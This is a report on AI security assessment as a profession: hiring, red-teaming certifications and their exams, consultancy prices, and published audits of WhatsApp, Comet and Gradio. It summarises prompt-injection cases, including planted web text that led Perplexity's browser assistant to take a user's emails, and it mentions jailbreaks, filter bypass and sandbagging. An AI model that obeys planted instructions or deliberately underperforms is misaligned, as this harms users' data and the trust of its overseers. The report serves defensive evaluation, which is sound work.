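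The clearest example of bad report writing concerns ordinary web software and appears in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. The report warned that a website could expose a sensitive system file if its public folder contained a link to that file, but someone would first have to put the link there. The person who received it complains that many vulnerability reports assume the attacker has already broken in. The equivalent for the insurer would be a report that an attacker who can edit the assistant's instructions can make it disclose records. That is true, but anyone with that access would have easier ways to get the records.

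A report also has to make sense to the people who will act on it. *how do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* is by a practitioner who spent a lot of time translating between AI safety researchers and security staff, who were more interested in privacy, compliance and reputational damage. Telling a claims manager that a claimant can obtain another customer's medical letter, for example, is likely to be much more effective than saying that the model can be jailbroken.

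### Security testers or AI researchers?

There is some disagreement about whether companies should look for these skills in security testers who learn about AI or in AI researchers.

The best evidence that a security-testing background suits this work comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team grew out of conventional red teaming and often succeeds with simple techniques. Several employers also seem to prefer this background. For example, the security company Horizon3.ai asks for deep experience of offensive security in its job advert *Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026).

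Microsoft's team can call on colleagues in one of the world's largest AI research organisations, so its success doesn't show that a security tester working alone would choose the right attacks. The team also tested only models available by October 2024, and simple techniques may not work as well on newer ones.

Schulhoff told Lenny's Podcast that companies should definitely employ an AI security researcher, because many conventional security engineers find it hard to understand how AI fails. *AI is creating a security problem most companies aren't staffed to handle* quotes him as saying, "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". His main argument is that a security engineer can fix a bug and be fairly sure it is gone, but a model may fail again when someone rewords the attack.

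Schulhoff's evidence comes largely from his contest. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, a broader criticism of the field, he says the contest collected over 600,000 attacks. These provide a lot of data about how models fail, but they don't show that AI researchers find more flaws in real products than security testers do. He also has a commercial interest because he has a course on AI red teaming, which Lenny's Podcast's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* links to.

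The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. In the same interview, Schulhoff said that AI red teaming alone is not that valuable, traditional security alone is not enough, and companies need people who understand both. Microsoft's team likewise recommends testing for both AI-specific and traditional security weaknesses.

*AI Security Interviews*, an undated guide by a practitioner, sensibly recommends hiring for the skills a team lacks and teaching the rest. A security team that knows little about AI should hire someone strong in machine learning, and a machine learning team should hire someone strong in security. The guide advises candidates to build and deploy a chatbot that retrieves documents, then build a deliberately vulnerable application. It also advises people from security to enter machine learning competitions. This advice assumes that people can learn the other field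 on the job, which seems likely, but the guide gives no data on how long that takes or how many succeed.

A fair comparison would give both groups the same AI products and the same amount of time, then count the serious flaws each found. Neither side cites such a comparison, and which group would do better probably depends on the target. Most of the insurer's assessment is application security, so a security tester who had spent a few months attacking LLM applications would probably do better on it than a machine learning researcher who had never tested a website. The researcher would probably do better at testing the safeguards of a new frontier model, where there may be no surrounding product to attack.

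## Courses and certifications, judged by what their exams test

An employer who can't watch an assessor at work may settle for a certificate. House (2026), in *Best AI Cybersecurity Certifications for 2026 [Ranked]*, wrote that AI security certifications barely existed 18 months earlier and that more than a dozen were now competing. House runs a training company, and most writing about these exams comes from people selling one. The most useful documents are the instructions to candidates, because issuers have to tell candidates what they must do to pass.

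### What each credential certifies

The credentials cover attacking AI systems, which is an assessor's job, and three other kinds of work: securing AI systems, managing their risks, and using AI in security work.

Five of the main credentials are in attacking AI systems. OffSec, known for its OSCP penetration testing exam, offers the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI), whose course is described in *AI-300*. GIAC is preparing the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), which goes with SANS Institute's *SEC536* course. The others are EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (COASP), Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*, and Hack The Box's Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE), announced in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026).

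Two more certifications focus on defence. GIAC AI Platform Security (GAIPS) is for people who secure and audit generative AI applications. In CompTIA's SecAI+ exam, 40% covers securing AI systems, 24% using AI in security work, 19% governance and 17% basic concepts. For people who manage AI risk, House lists AIGP, AAISM and TAISE, which cost between $459 and $799.

The GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) covers using AI to attack ordinary systems and the people who rely on them. Its objectives include phishing emails, deepfakes and malware. One objective involves getting past a language model's guardrails, but the purpose is to make the model write malware. GASAE, also from GIAC, covers AI-driven security automation.

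| Credential | Subject | Price | Exam | Pass mark | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec's OSAI | Attacking AI | From $1,749 with course | 24 hours of practical work, then 24 hours to submit a report | 75 of 100 | March 2026, first exams 15 July |
| GIAC's GAIPT | Attacking AI | Sold only with a course for now | Hands-on, length not given | Not given | General sale 9 February 2027 |
| EC-Council's COASP | Attacking AI, with some defence | From $1,699 with course | 6 hours, 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions | 60–85% | March 2026 |
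| Learn Prompting's AIRTP+ | Attacking language models | $299, or $1,199 with course | 24-hour window, 40 questions and 2 live challenges | Not given | Not given |
| Hack The Box's COAE | Attacking AI | Part of an annual subscription | 7 days of practical work, with a report | Not given | April 2026 |
| GIAC's GAIPS | Securing AI | Not given | Hands-on, length not given | Not given | General sale 28 July 2026 |
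| CompTIA's SecAI+ | Mostly securing AI | $359 | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes | 600 on a scale of 100–900 | February 2026 |
| GIAC's GOAA | Using AI to attack | Not given | 56 questions in 2 hours | 67% | January 2026 |

Most entry requirements are only advice. OffSec advises OSAI candidates to have solid cybersecurity fundamentals and a basic familiarity with language models. SANS expects students to be comfortable with web applications and APIs, but doesn't require a background in machine learning. CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT, including two in security. EC-Council formally requires two years' experience in information security for COASP, but exempts anyone who buys the official training.

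### Similar names for different jobs

GOAA, COAE and COASP all have "Offensive AI" in their full names, but GOAA certifies attacks that use AI, while the other two certify attacks on AI. *Retex*, Belt's account of preparing for and passing the COAE, warns readers about this difference. SANS Institute uses "Offensive AI" for its GOAA course and "Adversarial AI" for its GAIPT course, and Foster Nethercott is an author of both. If a manager hired a GOAA holder to test the insurer's claims assistant, the holder's certificate would cover phishing and malware rather than attacks on AI.

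SANS seems to have thought of a course on attacking AI systems fairly late. When GIAC promised four AI certifications by the end of 2026, it linked them to courses on using AI in attacks, securing language model applications, machine learning for security staff, and automation, but not to GAIPT's course.

The GIAC AI Penetration Tester also shares most of its name with a course from a company called Tonex. CISA's *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, an entry in a US government training catalogue, says the course covers both attacks on AI systems and the use of AI tools for ordinary penetration testing. The "red team" certificate in CyberWarFare Labs' *AI Red Team Analyst [AI-RTA]* was on offer for $29.

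Claims to be first don't help much either. EC-Council calls COASP the first certification built specifically for AI red teamers, and OffSec's *January 2026 Content & Platform Update* (2026) called OSAI "first-of-its-kind", but the two certifications launched about two weeks apart.

### What a candidate has to do to pass

OffSec describes its OSAI exam in by far the most detail. The exam is a simulated company network of ten machines, six of which form two chains of three. Each chain starts at a machine reachable from outside, and both lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network. A separate AI system is reachable only from inside. The last two machines have no deliberate flaws and carry no points.

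Each chain machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, and each one with a traditional weakness is worth 10. The separate AI system is worth 15 and the domain controller 5. OffSec doesn't state how many of the six chain machines have AI weaknesses, but the total comes to 100 only if there are four (4 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 15 + 5). The five AI targets are therefore worth 75 points, which is also the pass mark. A candidate must score on at least four of them to pass, because three plus all the other targets would total only 70.

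This design is sensible because a network penetration tester can't pass by ignoring the AI systems, and someone who knows only how to write prompts would have trouble moving through the network. The drawback of chaining the targets is that a candidate who gets stuck at both entry points scores nothing, even if they could have compromised the other six.

A candidate might be able to pass COASP without successfully attacking anything, depending on how EC-Council weights the questions. If all 70 counted equally, the five practical questions would be worth 7% of the marks, and a perfect multiple-choice score would exceed even the highest pass mark. EC-Council's pages disagree about the pass mark. *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, its page for exam applicants, gives a range of 60% to 85%, depending on the difficulty of the version a candidate receives. Its training page,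 *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, gives 70–80%.

The AIRTP+ and OSAI exams are both listed as 24 hours long, but for AIRTP+ this is the window for answering 40 questions and completing two live challenges, according to Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*. Two challenges are a small sample of anyone's ability to attack AI systems. Another page, Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, promises that the badge will show recruiters that the holder is in the "top 1%" of AI red teaming experts. This claim is just advertising, because nobody has a reliable count of AI red teamers, let alone a ranking.

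The COAE gives candidates seven days to assess a simulated company's AI systems. To pass, they must also write a "commercial-grade" technical report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The COAE also involves the most mathematics, at least in the preparation. Belt found that the three hardest of the 12 course modules were about adversarial machine learning, and that they were hard because of the calculus, not the tools.

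Belt's starting point was the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, and ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. Later attacks repeat this in smaller steps or change only a few pixels.

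Someone testing their own company's image or fraud classifier could use this directly. It would be much less useful on the insurer's assistant, because outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's gradients. Belt found the application security and language model parts of the course easy for someone with a penetration testing background.

GIAC describes its CyberLive exams as a hands-on replacement for multiple-choice tests. GOAA candidates have just over two minutes per question, which is enough to run a command and interpret the output but not to plan an attack. OSAI candidates have an average of three hours per scored machine. GAIPT could be close to either, and its official objectives don't show which. Four of the seven objectives require a candidate to "be familiar with" something and the other three to "understand" it, while the general description describes certified people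 as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

### OSAI and GAIPT, topic by topic

The OSAI column below is based on the 11-module syllabus from OffSec (2026) and the exam guide. The GAIPT column uses GIAC's exam objectives and list of areas covered, with details from the SANS course. A topic in a course may not come up in the exam.

| Topic | OSAI | GAIPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying AI systems | Yes | Yes |
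| Prompt injection | Yes, mainly through agents | Yes, direct and indirect |
| RAG | Yes | Yes |
| Agents and groups of agents | Yes | Yes |
| MCP and other tool connections | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Cloud platforms, model servers, containers | Model fingerprinting, process flaws, APIs |
| Recovering data from embeddings | Yes | No |
| Supply chain | Yes | Course description only |
| Threat modelling | Yes | No |
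| Moving through a company network | Yes, in the exam | No |
| Jailbreaks and alignment failures | No module | Yes |
| Attacks through images and audio | No module | In the course |
| Statistics of repeated attempts | No | No |
| Judging harm | No | No |
| Reporting to a client | Partly | Course description only |

The topics both courses teach cover most of the route a document takes through the insurer's assistant, so either course looks like reasonable preparation for attacking the assistant.

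OSAI goes further into the surrounding systems. It covers embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text and that a retriever uses to find relevant documents. An attacker who copied the insurer's embeddings might be able to reconstruct parts of the medical letters behind them. The supply chain module covers malicious datasets, model files and software components that a company installs without realising they are malicious.

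GAIPT covers the model's behaviour in more depth. Its course teaches many jailbreak methods, ways to work out which filter blocked an attack, and failures such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. One lab covers exploiting sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A claimant could use that tendency to get the insurer's assistant to confirm cover that the policy excludes.

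Neither syllabus mentions measuring how often an attack works, even though OffSec says that AI targets don't always give the same output for the same input. An OSAI candidate needs each attack to work only once to collect its points, but the insurer needs to know whether a hidden instruction works once in 50 attempts or every time. OffSec also requires a report that lets a competent reader replicate the attacks by copying and pasting, but the reader could paste the same text into a language model and see the attack fail.

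The SANS course comes a little closer to teaching measurement, since it covers the measured success rate behind each jailbreak technique. But learning someone else's figures is not the same as producing one for a new system. Of these courses, Learn Prompting's seems to teach the most about measurement, with notes on attack success rate "and its problems".

Both syllabuses also leave out how to judge harm. The OSAI exam network has a fixed set of targets with points attached, so candidates don't have to decide which findings matter. In a real assessment, someone would have to decide whether a leaked medical letter is worse than a false promise of cover. Learn Prompting has notes on the harms that companies care about and a project on chemical, biological and similar weapons, though neither would make a candidate an expert in those subjects.

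OSAI tests report writing strictly. Candidates lose points for missing steps or screenshots and can't send them later. OffSec's report template has an executive summary, an outline of the attack path and a walkthrough of each machine, but no section for repairs, the consequences to the business, or what the candidate didn't test. *Certified Training for AI Red Teaming*, a course page from Ensign InfoSecurity, an OffSec training partner in Singapore, promises that students will learn to put findings into "board-ready risk language", but a candidate could write a perfect OSAI report that a claims manager wouldn't understand. SANS Institute says its students will learn to explain their findings to the executives who fund AI projects, but GIAC's exam objectives for GAIPT don't mention reporting.

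### The case for practical exams

OffSec argues that attacking AI systems takes human judgment, which candidates can demonstrate only by carrying out attacks. In *Introducing OSAI* (2026), OffSec's chief executive, Ning Wang, calls this the "Human Differential", meaning the decisions people make to find logical flaws and work around the limits of language models. SANS similarly says that most security claims about AI products fail under sustained attack, so buyers need evidence from attackers instead of a sales presentation. Jeremy Rabson, who directs content and certifications at SANS, says the new certificates show that someone can secure AI, not just understand it.

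*Passed SecAI+ Perfect Score*, by an instructor who got full marks in CompTIA's exam, still argues that the bigger question is whether holders can do the work in real life. Hack The Box justified its own certificate by citing a ten-day contest in which only 43% of registrants completed even one challenge, though some of the rest probably never tried.

A practical exam very likely tests assessors better than multiple choice does, because many people can recognise the right answer without being able to carry out the attack. It still differs from a real assessment because the examiners have put weaknesses in the network and made sure they are exploitable. An OSAI candidate who has found nothing on a scored machine therefore knows to keep looking, but an assessor in the same position has to decide whether the product is secure or the testing was poor. The two OSAI machines without flaws could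 have tested this skill, but candidates get no points for correctly reporting that those machines are safe.

Time pressure is another difference between the exam and client work. OffSec allows breaks during its 24-hour exam but doesn't stop the clock, which favours people who can work through the night. Most clients would prefer an assessor who comes back to a problem after sleeping.

### What would show that an exam works

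Passing an exam is informative only if the marking is consistent, the score predicts performance at work, and the candidate did their own work. No public study of these exams seems to have tested any of these conditions.

Marking is the easiest part to check. Two graders could score the same reports without seeing each other's marks, and the issuer could publish how often they agreed. That percentage would need to be corrected for chance. Two graders who each passed 80% of candidates at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For graders with that pass rate, 80% agreement would be less than 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OSAI candidates submit a specific correct answer for each target, which should make part of the marking reliable, but graders can also deduct points when they judge a report incomplete.

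To test whether scores predict performance, researchers could ask everyone who took the exam, including those who failed, to assess the same AI product with known flaws. Judges who hadn't seen the exam results would then count the serious flaws each person found. The researchers would have to account for experience, since people who pass a 24-hour hacking exam were probably good at hacking before they enrolled. If the exam merely picks out experienced penetration testers, an employer could learn almost as much from a CV.

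The issuers do publish some evidence that they prepare their exams carefully. GIAC set GOAA's pass mark with a psychometric standard-setting study, in which experts typically estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. EC-Council tries out each version of its exam on a sample group and rates the difficulty of every question. These procedures help set a fair pass mark for the questions chosen, but they can't show that the questions were the right ones.

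Outsiders can't easily check what the exams test. OffSec prohibits candidates from discussing its exams online. Belt describes the format of the Hack The Box exam and how to prepare for it, but none of the tasks, explaining that the company threatens legal action against anyone who publishes exam content. The secrecy is reasonable because leaked answers would ruin the exams, but it leaves the public relying on the issuers' descriptions.

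### AI models in the exam

ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported that OffSec banned ChatGPT from its exams soon after the chatbot appeared. Most of the ban still stands. In its general policy, OffSec compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, and in its OSCP+ exam guide it says the exam is meant to test skill at exploiting weaknesses, not at automating the process.

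OSAI, by contrast, lets candidates use any AI tool. OffSec strongly encourages them to, and says those who don't will "likely find the exam extremely challenging". Allowing AI makes the exam closer to the job, since many red teamers already use it, and means that using a model isn't cheating.

A pass now reflects both the candidate and the model. Some AI agents can already carry out attacks unaided, so an agent might earn many of the points by itself. OffSec could measure this by running the best available agents through the exam unaided and publishing their scores. If they scored 20, a pass would be strong evidence for OffSec's argument about human judgment, but if they scored 75, it would mainly show that the candidate had access to a good agent. No such baseline seems to be public.

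TCM Security, another training company, lets candidates use AI if they disclose in the report where, why and how they used it, but forbids using it to generate the answers. Breaches of that rule would be hard to detect. According to Belt, the COAE's seven days are unproctored, so little would stop a candidate from getting help from a friend or a model.

Other professions have also found it harder to supervise exams taken at home. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the accountancy body ACCA decided to return most of its exams to test centres from March 2026 because cheating methods had outpaced its safeguards. OSAI avoids part of this problem by allowing candidates to use AI, but OffSec still has to detect help from other people during the 24-hour exam.

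### How long a certificate stays meaningful

According to OffSec, everyone who passes its exam receives both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless the holder completes continuing education. Ensign InfoSecurity writes that OSAI+ requires an additional advanced exam, but OffSec is more likely to be right about its own certification. AIRTP+ lasts two years. GOAA lasts four, and holders of GIAC certificates renew them by earning 36 training credits or retaking the exam, according to SANS Institute's *SEC595*. EC-Council requires 120 credits over three years. CompTIA expects to retire the current version of SecAI+ about three years after launch.

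These periods are long for this subject. The GAIPT course description lists ten jailbreak techniques and eight ways to get past filters, some of which will probably stop working on new models within months. Knowledge of permissions, networks and web applications should stay useful much longer, which is one advantage of OSAI's emphasis on them. Earning credits shows that a holder has attended some training, but not that they can attack a current system.

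OSAI lets candidates use AI, so if OffSec kept the same network while models improved, the exam would get easier every few months. A certificate from July 2026 could then be worth more than one from July 2027, even though the two would look identical. OffSec can prevent this by making the targets harder, but employers would need to know that it had done so.

### Whether employers ask for them

House analysed more than 75 job postings from March 2026, sorted them by type of work, and matched the leading certificates to each type. For assessors, he recommends CAISP, a $999 package from Practical DevSecOps. Its exam has five practical challenges in six hours, plus a report. A match like this shows that the syllabus resembles the job, but not that employers ask for the certificate.

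There seems to be no public count of how many job postings name OSAI, GAIPT or any of their competitors. SANS found that certifications are the most common way to validate skills, but that finding covers security certificates in general, many of which employers have known for decades. In the assessor adverts described earlier, employers put most weight on experience or, for research posts, publications.

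Probably few employers ask for these certificates yet. Candidates could first sit the OSAI exam on 15 July 2026, and results take up to ten business days after a candidate submits the report, so the first holders have had the certificate for about four months. GAIPT isn't on general sale. For now, a candidate who already has the skills would probably gain more from showing an employer a good sanitised report than from buying another exam. Someone moving from ordinary penetration testing might still find a course worth the money for its labs, whatever employers think of the certificate.

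## Consultancies and audit firms: what they sell and what it costs

A company without its own assessors can hire a firm, but before signing, it usually sees little more than the firm's service page and a quote. Some suppliers to the UK government also publish day rates, and a few clients publish the reports they paid for. These reports are by far the best evidence of what the work involves, although clients choose which ones to publish.

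### When the firms entered

Trail of Bits has one of the earliest dated projects among the security consultancies. Its *SafeTensors* (2023) records a two-week review, in March 2023, of a file format for storing models. The firm also announced a machine learning and AI practice that would combine safety and security methods.

The compliance assessor Schellman was offering AI tests by April 2024. Its article *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) is for companies whose customers were "starting to ask for AI-specific penetration tests". In the first half of 2025, the AI/ML Security team at NCC Group, a large British security firm, worked on the assessment for Meta described in the firm's *Public Report* (2025).

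Kroll, KoreLogic, SRLabs and TrustedSec all sell AI testing, but their service pages give no launch date, and neither does the KPMG brochure described earlier. Any of these firms could have done confidential work before advertising it, so the available dates show only when a service was publicly visible.

### Five types of service

The firms use different names for their services, but most of what they sell fits one of five types.

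| Type | What the client gets | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI module in a web test | Prompt attacks added to an ordinary application test | Training data, model files and anything the tester can't reach |
| Full assessment of an AI application | Tests of the model, its tools, its permissions and the software around it | The model provider's own systems, and whether the client's defenders would notice an attack |
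| Attack simulation against a whole company | An imitation of a real attacker with a goal | Every route the attackers didn't take |
| Model and supply-chain review | Checks on data, model files, libraries and training systems | What the finished product allows its users to do |
| Governance or compliance review | Policies, risk assessments and legal advice | Whether the controls hold when someone attacks them |

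Kroll, a risk consultancy, sells the first type. Its *AI Security Testing Services* states that all Kroll's LLM assessments take place within a web application penetration test, so someone always checks the ordinary software too. Kroll relies on a survey of the client's developers for components its testers can't reach, so the quality of that part of the assessment is limited by the developers' answers. Schellman similarly suggests testing AI alongside a client's regular quarterly or annual test. It also advises clients who have trained or fine-tuned a model to have the training data examined, which goes beyond a typical web test.

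SRLabs, a German security consultancy, offers a full assessment and describes its method in unusual detail. According to SRLabs' *AI Security*, its testers start with configuration, then look at identity and privileges, then at the application, and attack the model last. They work first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompts and tools, and finally with the code. They also check whether each tool does what its description tells the model, because a poisoned tool can return correct results while forwarding data elsewhere. KoreLogic sells a similar test of agents, along with security evaluations of third-party AI products that a client is considering buying.

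Service pages also use "red team" loosely. TrustedSec's *AI Cybersecurity Consulting*, for example, lists a red team service that consists of prompt injection, data extraction and other attacks on AI systems, so the service is closer to an application assessment.

SRLabs uses the term only for simulations that meet TIBER or DORA, two European schemes for testing financial firms against realistic attackers. Such an exercise could show the insurer whether its security team would notice someone stealing medical letters, but it might not test the claims assistant if the attackers found an easier way in.

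For model and supply-chain reviews, Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* lists checks on machine learning libraries, the origin of training data, and hardware. Such reviews can also cover software that many companies share. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics began an audit of 25 widely used open-source AI projects, from training platforms to agents. A flaw in one of those projects could affect the insurer even if its own developers made no mistakes.

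Governance work varies most between firms. TrustedSec reviews how a client's staff use AI and helps write the rules for it. Schellman recommends pairing a penetration test with certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. SRLabs works out whether the EU AI Act applies to a system and under which article, but turns down ISO 42001 projects that don't include technical testing.

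SRLabs also declines work that is mainly about alignment, content safety or bias, whereas KoreLogic sells bias and fairness testing. If the insurer's main worry was that the assistant treated some claimants worse than others, it could hire KoreLogic but not SRLabs.

### Published prices

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) gives the best-known range of prices buyers can expect, from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, meaning the model plus all the software and infrastructure around it. The research company also found that infrastructure and interfaces often go untested because of cost, which it considers a mistake.

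Newer prices come from the Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue where suppliers list services for UK public bodies. One supplier's rate card from January 2026, in Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2026), gives daily rates of £1,600 for AI penetration testing, £1,200 for ordinary penetration testing under the CREST scheme, £1,800 for a red team and £2,000 for AI consultancy.

On that card, AI testing costs a third more than ordinary testing, but other listings don't show a consistent premium. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* costs £950 to £1,250 a day, and Somniac Security lists AI security advice on the Digital Marketplace at £900 to £1,500. For conventional tests, Pentest Cyber's *Penetration Testing* costs £900 a day, while Pen Test Partners lists £1,200 to £1,750 on the Digital Marketplace. An AI red team from one firm could therefore cost less than an ordinary penetration test from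 another.

These are list prices, and public records of what clients paid are rare. In one, the UK's science department, DSIT, awarded a contract worth £160,750 before tax for "Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts", with price as the only listed award criterion. That would buy about 100 days at £1,600, though the supplier may have charged on some other basis.

The government has also bought ordinary penetration testing for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The notice DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) covers testing of the institute's own systems and uses its former name.

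### A fee for the claims assistant

The insurer from the first section could use the January 2026 rate to estimate a fee. The day counts below are made up, like the insurer, and cover the whole engagement from threat model to retest.

| Work | Days | Fee at £1,600 a day | Days at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | 2 | £3,200 | 2 |
| Uploads, parser and index | 3 | £4,800 | 1 |
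| Separation of customers' records | 3 | £4,800 | 2 |
| Email and records tools, attacked directly | 3 | £4,800 | 2 |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 6 | £9,600 | 2 |
| Cloud configuration, logins and admin pages | 3 | £4,800 | 0 |
| Judging harm with the claims department | 1 | £1,600 | 0 |
| Report | 2 | £3,200 | 2 |
| Retest | 1 | £1,600 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **£38,400** | **12** |

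The full test costs about $51,000, towards the lower end of Forrester's range. At Razorthorn's rates, the same 24 days would cost £22,800 to £30,000. The choice of supplier can therefore change the bill almost as much as halving the work does.

Halving the budget cuts the time spent attacking the system by more than half, from 18 days to seven, because the assessor still has to agree the scope, write the report and retest the fixes. With two days for prompt injection instead of six, the assessor could still run each hidden instruction 50 times, since software can automate the runs. But the assessor would not have time to work out why an instruction failed and write a better one, and would probably skip the long conversations.

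The shorter test also leaves out cloud configuration, logins and admin pages, which could cost the client more than it saves. SRLabs describes an enterprise AI assistant whose operator had left a debugging mode on in the live system. SRLabs used this to obtain administrator credentials, and then the identity tokens the assistant held, without touching the model. The 12-day test in the table would probably miss a flaw like that.

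With fewer days, SRLabs would presumably cut the AI tests first, since it starts with configuration and identity. That looks like the better choice for many products, but a client who asked for an AI test might feel cheated by a report that barely covers AI. Unless the report lists what the assessor left out, the insurer's board could have trouble telling 12 days' work from 24.

### Two firms, one AI product

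Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine the same AI system in WhatsApp before launch, and both reports are public. The system lets a user send a batch of messages to a language model and get a summary back. It runs in trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a server's hardware designed so that even Meta can't read the messages.

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work by NCC Group. None was rated high, three were medium, 14 low and four informational. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) is the report by Trail of Bits. The summary in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high, and 12 weeks of effort, or about 60 person-days, since Trail of Bits counts effort in person-weeks.

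Neither fee is public. At £1,600 a day, Trail of Bits' work would have cost £96,000, and NCC Group's would have cost £184,000 (about $246,000), which is above the top of Forrester's range.

The table sorts the findings by their titles. A few could go in more than one row.

| Type of finding | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the server runs the right software on genuine hardware | 9 | 11 |
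| Encryption, keys and users' anonymity | 4 | 8 |
| Server set-up and hardening | 5 | 8 |
| Logging | 2 | 1 |
| The model's behaviour | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **28** |

Only one of the 49 findings Meta paid for concerns what the model might do. About a third of each list covers server set-up and logging, and these findings are the closest to ordinary software flaws. They include a service that ran with full administrator privileges and encryption libraries with known holes. Most of the rest needed people who understand cryptography or secure hardware, so a web tester who had learned prompt injection would have missed most of the findings.

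NCC Group's only finding about the model was a prompt injection. Someone who joined a group chat late might plant text that made another member's summary leak earlier messages the newcomer couldn't see. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the finding low because the model couldn't use any sensitive tools and other members of the chat would probably see the planted text. Like Microsoft's red team, they recommend limiting what a manipulated model can do.

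Prompt injection was much more serious in Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit from April 2025, before the browser's launch. The testers built several attacks that could take a user's emails from Gmail when the user asked the assistant to summarise a malicious page. One attack worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the fraud, so an assessor who had started with the corrected version might have recorded a pass.

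The insurer's assistant can send email, so it is more like Comet's assistant, which could act in accounts where the user was already logged in, than WhatsApp's summariser, which could only write a summary. This is a good reason not to cut the days spent on prompt injection too far.

A review of Gradio, by contrast, found only conventional flaws. Gradio is a widely used open-source library that gives machine learning models a web interface. Its owner, Hugging Face, hired Trail of Bits to examine it, according to Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024). Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 findings, including web pages that trusted requests from the wrong sites, uploads that could carry hostile scripts, and secrets left in code. It rates eight of the findings as high severity.

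None of the flaws found in Gradio involved a model, which isn't surprising because the library only displays models and the reviewers weren't asked to attack one. The Comet account is all about prompt injection because Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the AI features. The flaws in a published report depend on what the client wanted examined as well as what was wrong with the product, so these reports, like Microsoft's five cases, can't establish how common ordinary flaws are.

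### When assessors disagree

The WhatsApp reports also allow a rare comparison of two firms' judgement. Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that the client didn't properly check the firmware version reported by the server's processor. Trail of Bits rated this high and NCC Group rated it low. Both also seem to have noticed that some signed proofs never expired, which could let an attacker keep running an old server image with known flaws. NCC Group gave this the higher rating, medium, while Trail of Bits rated it informational.

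The results differ partly because the firms measure different things. NCC Group combines a flaw's impact, the difficulty of exploiting it and other factors into one score. Trail of Bits reports severity and difficulty separately, so a damaging flaw that is very hard to exploit can still have high severity. The difference in the number of high findings, eight against none, therefore reflects the scoring systems more than the security of WhatsApp.

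The firms' lists of findings also differ. Trail of Bits reported a high-severity flaw that let a malicious host feed harmful configuration tables into the sealed machine, and nothing on NCC Group's list obviously matches it. NCC Group found the prompt injection, which Trail of Bits did not list. The firms may have examined different versions of the code or had different instructions, so the differences don't prove that either was careless, but they support NCC Group's warning that no review could be exhaustive, even with more time.

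NCC Group discloses other limits of its Meta review. It relied mainly on reading source code and didn't examine the outside companies that run parts of the service or the many software components that Meta's code depends on. It also warned that the code might change before launch. In its review of Google's Private AI Compute, NCC Group (2025) again listed components that it had covered only partly. Service pages rarely include this kind of information.

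The reports show that clients act on findings. Meta fixed 16 of the 21 issues NCC Group found, left one unfixed because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

### What a service page can prove

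A service page is good evidence that a firm offers a type of work, but it can't show that the firm does the work well, has done much of it, or finds flaws that matter.

It can even be unclear what a firm is selling. Cantium Business Solutions' *EIS (Cantium) AI Penetration Testing*, another listing in the government catalogue, describes software that uses AI to detect threats, not a test of AI systems. Advai claims in its listing that its stress testing and red teaming of AI have "no known market equivalents", but Razorthorn sells AI red teaming in the same catalogue.

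Claims about volume of work or years of experience are also hard to use. Kroll advertises more than 100,000 hours of offensive security work a year and more than 30 experts with LLM experience, but doesn't say how many of those hours were spent on AI. KoreLogic displays "20+ Years Experience" at the top of its AI page, but most of that experience must be in other kinds of security testing, since products built on language models are only a few years old.

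Trail of Bits has much more AI security experience than its own AI page suggests. The page shows a count of just two public AI engagements, totalling six person-weeks, the later of them in October 2023. The firm files its WhatsApp and Gradio reviews under application security, and it lists audits from September 2026 of OpenAI's OpenClaw and Google's Private AI Compute elsewhere on its site.

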